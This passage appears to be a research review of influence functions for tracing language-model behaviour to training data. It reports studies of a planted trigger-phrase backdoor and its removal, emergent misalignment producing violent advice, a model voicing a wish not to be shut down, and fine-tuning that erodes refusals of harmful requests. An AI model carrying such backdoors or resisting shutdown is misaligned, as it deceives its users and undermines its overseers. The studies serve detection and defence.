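The sampling settings add to the uncertainty because γ and β help define the local distribution. Changing them changes the quantity being estimated, so a better sampler can't determine which values are right. Kreer and colleagues found that scores on CIFAR-10 were stable across a wide range of settings as long as the sampled losses had settled, but this wasn't true of the language model. They also suggest varying the settings to study influence at coarser and finer scales.

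The pull towards the trained weights can also hide what a network has memorized, as it does in the PBRF. In the earlier model f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, the training point with input (0, 1) has no Bayesian influence on the average prediction, even though b depends entirely on that point. The point does influence its own average loss, because it narrows the distribution of b. Using the loss as the output would therefore at least show that the point matters.

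Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out the difference between a local average and what a network does when training continues. Truong trained small transformers on modular addition, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps at 114 checkpoints, and continued training three times from each checkpoint with different batches. After 500 steps, the responses had a reproducibility score of 0.93, where 1 means no variation between repeats. They became less reproducible over longer periods.

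Truong's experiment shows that the actual response can be measured reliably over a short period. It doesn't show that local averages predict the wrong response, because Truong changed the weight decay rather than the data and did not compute susceptibilities. Researchers could use the same design to test susceptibilities directly, by shifting the data slightly at a checkpoint, continuing training from there several times, and comparing the average change with the predicted one.

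## The choice of output to trace, tested on classifiers and language models

An influence score depends on the output it traces. For a classifier, that could be the loss on a test example or the logit of the correct class, which is its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. It could also be a margin, which measures how far the correct class scores above the others. A hard margin compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring other class, while a soft margin uses all of them.

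The earlier classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, class A 0.3 and class B 0.2. The table shows how three training points, each with a different effect on its logits, influence four outputs.

| Effect of extra weight on the point | Correct logit | Hard margin | Soft margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three logits at a rate of 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the logit of A at a rate of 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
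| Lowers the logit of B at a rate of 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The first point has the largest influence on the logit but changes no probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The second point is the most helpful by the hard margin, which ignores class B. The third is the most helpful by the soft margin and the loss.

For a single test example, the loss and the soft margin give the same ranking of training points by influence. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is −log p and the soft margin is log(p/(1 − p)), so anything that raises p improves both. The rankings can differ when we average over many test examples. Raising the soft margin lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, so the average loss mostly reflects examples with low p, while the average margin weights all examples equally.

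### Three choices behind a score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score has a definite meaning only once the behavior, the intervention and the training process are fixed. The behavior is the output to measure. The intervention is a change such as removing a training point or giving it more weight. The training process, which responds to the intervention, could be a full retraining or a single gradient step. Two methods that differ in any of these can disagree even if both are exact. Bae and colleagues had made a similar distinction between "gaps" and "errors", but mainly for the training process.

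Li and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, small images of clothing in ten classes. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so the training loss had a single minimum and they could compute the responses accurately. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images. They then changed the three choices one at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

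| Choice | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Output | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Output | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

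A τ of 0.408 means the loss and the logit put about 70% of pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues measured the actual change in each output after one gradient step, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement.

The last row compares the effect of one more update on a training image with the response that influence functions estimate. The two put 52% of pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. The one-step response leaves out the inverse Hessian, so it ignores how the other training images limit the change in the weights. Kendall's τ measures agreement over the whole ranking, but agreement was better at the top, where the highest 5% of the two lists overlapped by 38%, compared with about 5% by chance. Comparing gradients can therefore find some of the same influential images, but it reproduces the full ranking poorly.

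A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for the output and the training process, but for the intervention, the agreement between removing an image and giving it extra weight fell to about zero. Li and colleagues treat the two interventions as different questions. In a smooth model, though, removing an image and adding a tiny weight should give nearly the same ranking once the signs match, as they did on FashionMNIST. Noise from re-optimizing the network may better explain the lack of agreement.

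### Mislabeled images and planted errors

Researchers often judge a ranking by whether it finds faulty examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them mislabeled, and ranked the images by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 correctly labeled ones. They tried three methods: gradient similarity, which compares gradients at the final weights; TracIn, which adds up such comparisons over saved checkpoints; and LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian.

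The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every mislabeled image ranks above every correctly labeled one and about 0.2 if the order is random.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

TracIn looks like the worst of the three methods when the output is the loss, but it is the best when the output is the logit. Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.1 when it used the loss. Removing random images lowered test accuracy.

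The table shows whether the ranking finds images with wrong labels, and the retraining shows whether removing the selected images changes the model. Neither result shows that the ranking works better than sorting the images by training loss, because it was compared only with random selection and two measures of similarity.

The best output to trace also depended on the kind of error. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 examples they replaced the answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they kept the answer but took the explanation from a different question. Ranking the examples at random would score about 0.1 for either kind of error.

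Tracing the logit of the answer, or its margin over the other choices, found the wrong answers with scores of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with only 0.11 to 0.13 for tracing the loss on the explanation. Tracing the loss on the explanation was better at finding the mismatched explanations, scoring 0.596 with gradient similarity, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. Tracing the loss on the full response did poorly on wrong answers, probably because the answer is a single letter among many words.

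In another experiment, they planted a backdoor in the same model, so that a trigger phrase led to a wrong answer only if the prompt also contained a certain context. The training data included 500 examples of this and 500 in which the phrase appeared in a harmless context with the right answer. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the harmful examples when it traced the logit of the answer, 0.481 with the loss on the full response, and 0.104 with the loss on the explanation.

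Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples, about 420 of which were harmful, and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost as low as the 5.0% they got by removing all the harmful examples. This is strong evidence that the selected examples caused the behavior, though it is a favorable case for the method because the model could not have learned to respond to the trigger from anything else in the data.

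The logit again worked better than the loss on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but on Llama it scored only 0.464, while a simple comparison of the model's internal representations scored 0.626. Li and colleagues knew which examples they had corrupted, so they could see which output worked best. Someone investigating an unexplained behavior would have to try several outputs and check the selected examples by retraining.

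### Containing a fact and changing a prediction

Removing a training example that states a fact may not change the model's answer, for instance if thousands of other documents also state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Examples that don't state the fact can also affect the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a model that named Prague as the Czech capital only after they removed sentences about Warsaw from its training data, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

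The first large study of influence in language models, by Grosse and colleagues, mostly examined the content of the influential texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) summarizes the study, which covered models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The researchers traced responses such as one in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top-ranked training texts shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI.

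Likewise, for an arithmetic word problem, the most influential text for the smallest model shared the word "clip" with the problem, while the most influential text for the largest model explained how to solve a similar one. When the researchers translated the shutdown response into Korean and Turkish, the English texts that had been influential for the original kept much more of their influence in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

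A small share of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but no single text had much influence. Anthropic concludes that the models were not simply reciting individual examples. On average, influence was spread fairly evenly over the layers, but for particular responses, the bottom and top layers reflected wording and the middle layers reflected broader themes.

These findings describe which texts receive high scores. They suggest how a larger model might generalize, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a 52-billion-weight model without those texts to see whether its responses changed.

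Later studies of tracing facts were less encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, which found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who found that the search method BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words.

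### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted to find out what influential texts contain, so they first checked that the texts they were looking for mattered. They chose a grammatical phenomenon or a fact, removed the sentences containing it from a corpus, and trained two models from the same initial weights, one on the full corpus and the other on what remained. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the GPT-2-type models had 125 million or 356 million weights.

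They tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The other pairs tested "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"), and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation.

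They then kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they searched a sample of five million training sentences for the ten with the largest difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one. Like a margin, this difference measures influence on what separates the two sentences rather than on what they have in common.

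The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the share of the top ten that contained the phenomenon. Only TrackStar and K-FAC correct for curvature.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full / filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0% / 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
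| Word order in questions | 58.7% / 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "Himself" and similar words | 75.0% / 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three for every phenomenon, but BM25 was perfect for "himself" and similar words and matched K-FAC on word order in questions. The perfect score is weak evidence that BM25 finds influential sentences. If two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", a search for the difference finds sentences with "himself", and these count as correct whether or not they affected the model.

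Shared words also explain much of what was retrieved using influence scores. Of the retrieved sentences that contained the phenomenon, 79% to 99% used the same word or construction as the test sentence. Many of the others were less directly related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

The results for "himself" are consistent with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence becomes more abstract with scale. As the training sets grew, fewer of the top sentences contained words like "himself" and more contained related constructions. But the model trained on the largest set was also larger, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

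Facts were harder to trace. For the model trained on the general corpus, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

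In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, unlike in Chang and colleagues' test. When the traced output is the difference between a right and a wrong answer, BM25 has only the answer to search for, so it can't rank sentences higher for also naming the fact's other entity. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues searched with the correct statement alone, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

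Removing the evidence also had less effect on facts than on most of the grammar. The Wikipedia model knew 659 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training data. The researchers then removed every sentence that named both entities in one of these facts, and often sentences that named only one. The model trained on the filtered data still knew 398 of the facts, so it must have relied on other evidence or on general expectations about likely answers.

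It lost the other 261 but also got 158 right that the full model had missed. Losing the evidence for those 158 facts can't explain why it got them right, so some of the 261 losses may also have other causes, such as competing answers or the different order of the training data. If so, the low retrieval figures for facts are partly due to questions whose answers didn't depend on the removed sentences.

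The paired models test whether a whole group of sentences changes predictions, while the retrieval figures show whether the highest-scoring sentences belong to that group. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the sentences that each method retrieved, so a retrieved sentence without the phenomenon may have been a mistake or a real influence. They mention a study by Dai and colleagues in which, for 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

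### A direction inside the network

The loss on one response depends on its exact wording, while researchers often want to know about a broader trait, such as flattery or malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a direction inside the network instead. If a(x) is the list of values that a chosen layer computes for an input x, and v is a direction in which these values move when the trait is present, the output is

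f_v(x) = v · a(x).

The gradient of f_v replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The direction can come from a linear probe trained to detect the trait from the layer's values, or from a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half harmful and half benign, and ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

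On all four data sets, selecting by the direction changed the ratings more than selecting by the loss. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. Part of this rise may come from a higher share of harmful examples, since half of the original data was benign. Still, the experiment tests whether the selected examples change the model's behavior, not just whether they look harmful.

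One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features to see which topics had influenced the answer. The top topics included legal terms and tax relief when the traced output was the loss, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when it was the evil direction. Some of the irrelevant matches in earlier studies may therefore come from tracing the loss on a particular text, not only from a poor approximation of the Hessian.

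The calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, excluding the time to fit the curvature. Kowal and colleagues also tried a much simpler score, v · a(z), which measures how strongly a training example activates the direction. They obtain it by replacing the inverse Hessian and then the remaining matrix with the identity, and by using the example's activation instead of a gradient. The score therefore ignores how training changes the weights. It took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed to find harmful examples among arithmetic solutions with mistakes, which don't look evil.

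On ordinary data, the simple score did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public data set written by volunteers. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simple score ranked as safest gave the same 67 with an evil rating of 0.8. Tracing the direction with influence functions worked better than tracing the loss only when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. All of these evil ratings are close to zero on a scale of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about removing serious misbehavior.

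### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence function predicts the effect of changing a training example's weight, so the most direct test is to delete the selected examples or give them more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, and also tried replacing the responses in the same examples. They wanted to change how often a language model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

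They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples of instructions and responses. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the examples by influence on the probability of 300 responses that decline to answer. They took the 1,600 examples predicted to raise this probability most ("helpful") and the 1,600 predicted to lower it most ("harmful"). Then they retrained each model from the start after deleting a set, doubling its weight, or keeping its instructions and replacing the responses. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

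Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, often no larger than with random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the selected responses had a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues replaced them with ones such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer", and the table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined to answer.

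| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also refused more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the "harmful" examples were rewritten.

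Rewriting random examples had less effect than rewriting those chosen by influence score. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The scores were therefore useful for finding examples relevant to the behavior, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of changing those examples' weights.

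Koh and Liang's formula for changing a training point subtracts the old version's influence from the new one's. Replacing a response that discourages the behavior with one that encourages it therefore removes a negative influence and adds a positive one, which may be why the "harmful" examples often worked best. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new responses, the scores of the "harmful" examples changed sign and shifted the most. They had chosen the examples by the old responses' influence alone, so the experiment doesn't test how well the difference between the new and old influences would select them.

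The pattern was similar when they traced refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting either the "helpful" or the "harmful" examples lowered the score to 0.825, although the predicted effects were opposite. Deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply with every request lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631.

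Rewriting the same examples as refusals raised the HarmBench score only to 0.859 and lowered the model's score on a test of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous from 0.516 to 0.252.

Deletion was far more effective in Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, where the model could learn the behavior only from the planted examples and the ranking found most of them. A model can learn to decline questions from many examples, so the ones that remain may make up for the 1,600 that Luo and colleagues deleted. Rewriting can work even when similar examples remain, because it adds 1,600 examples of the desired behavior.
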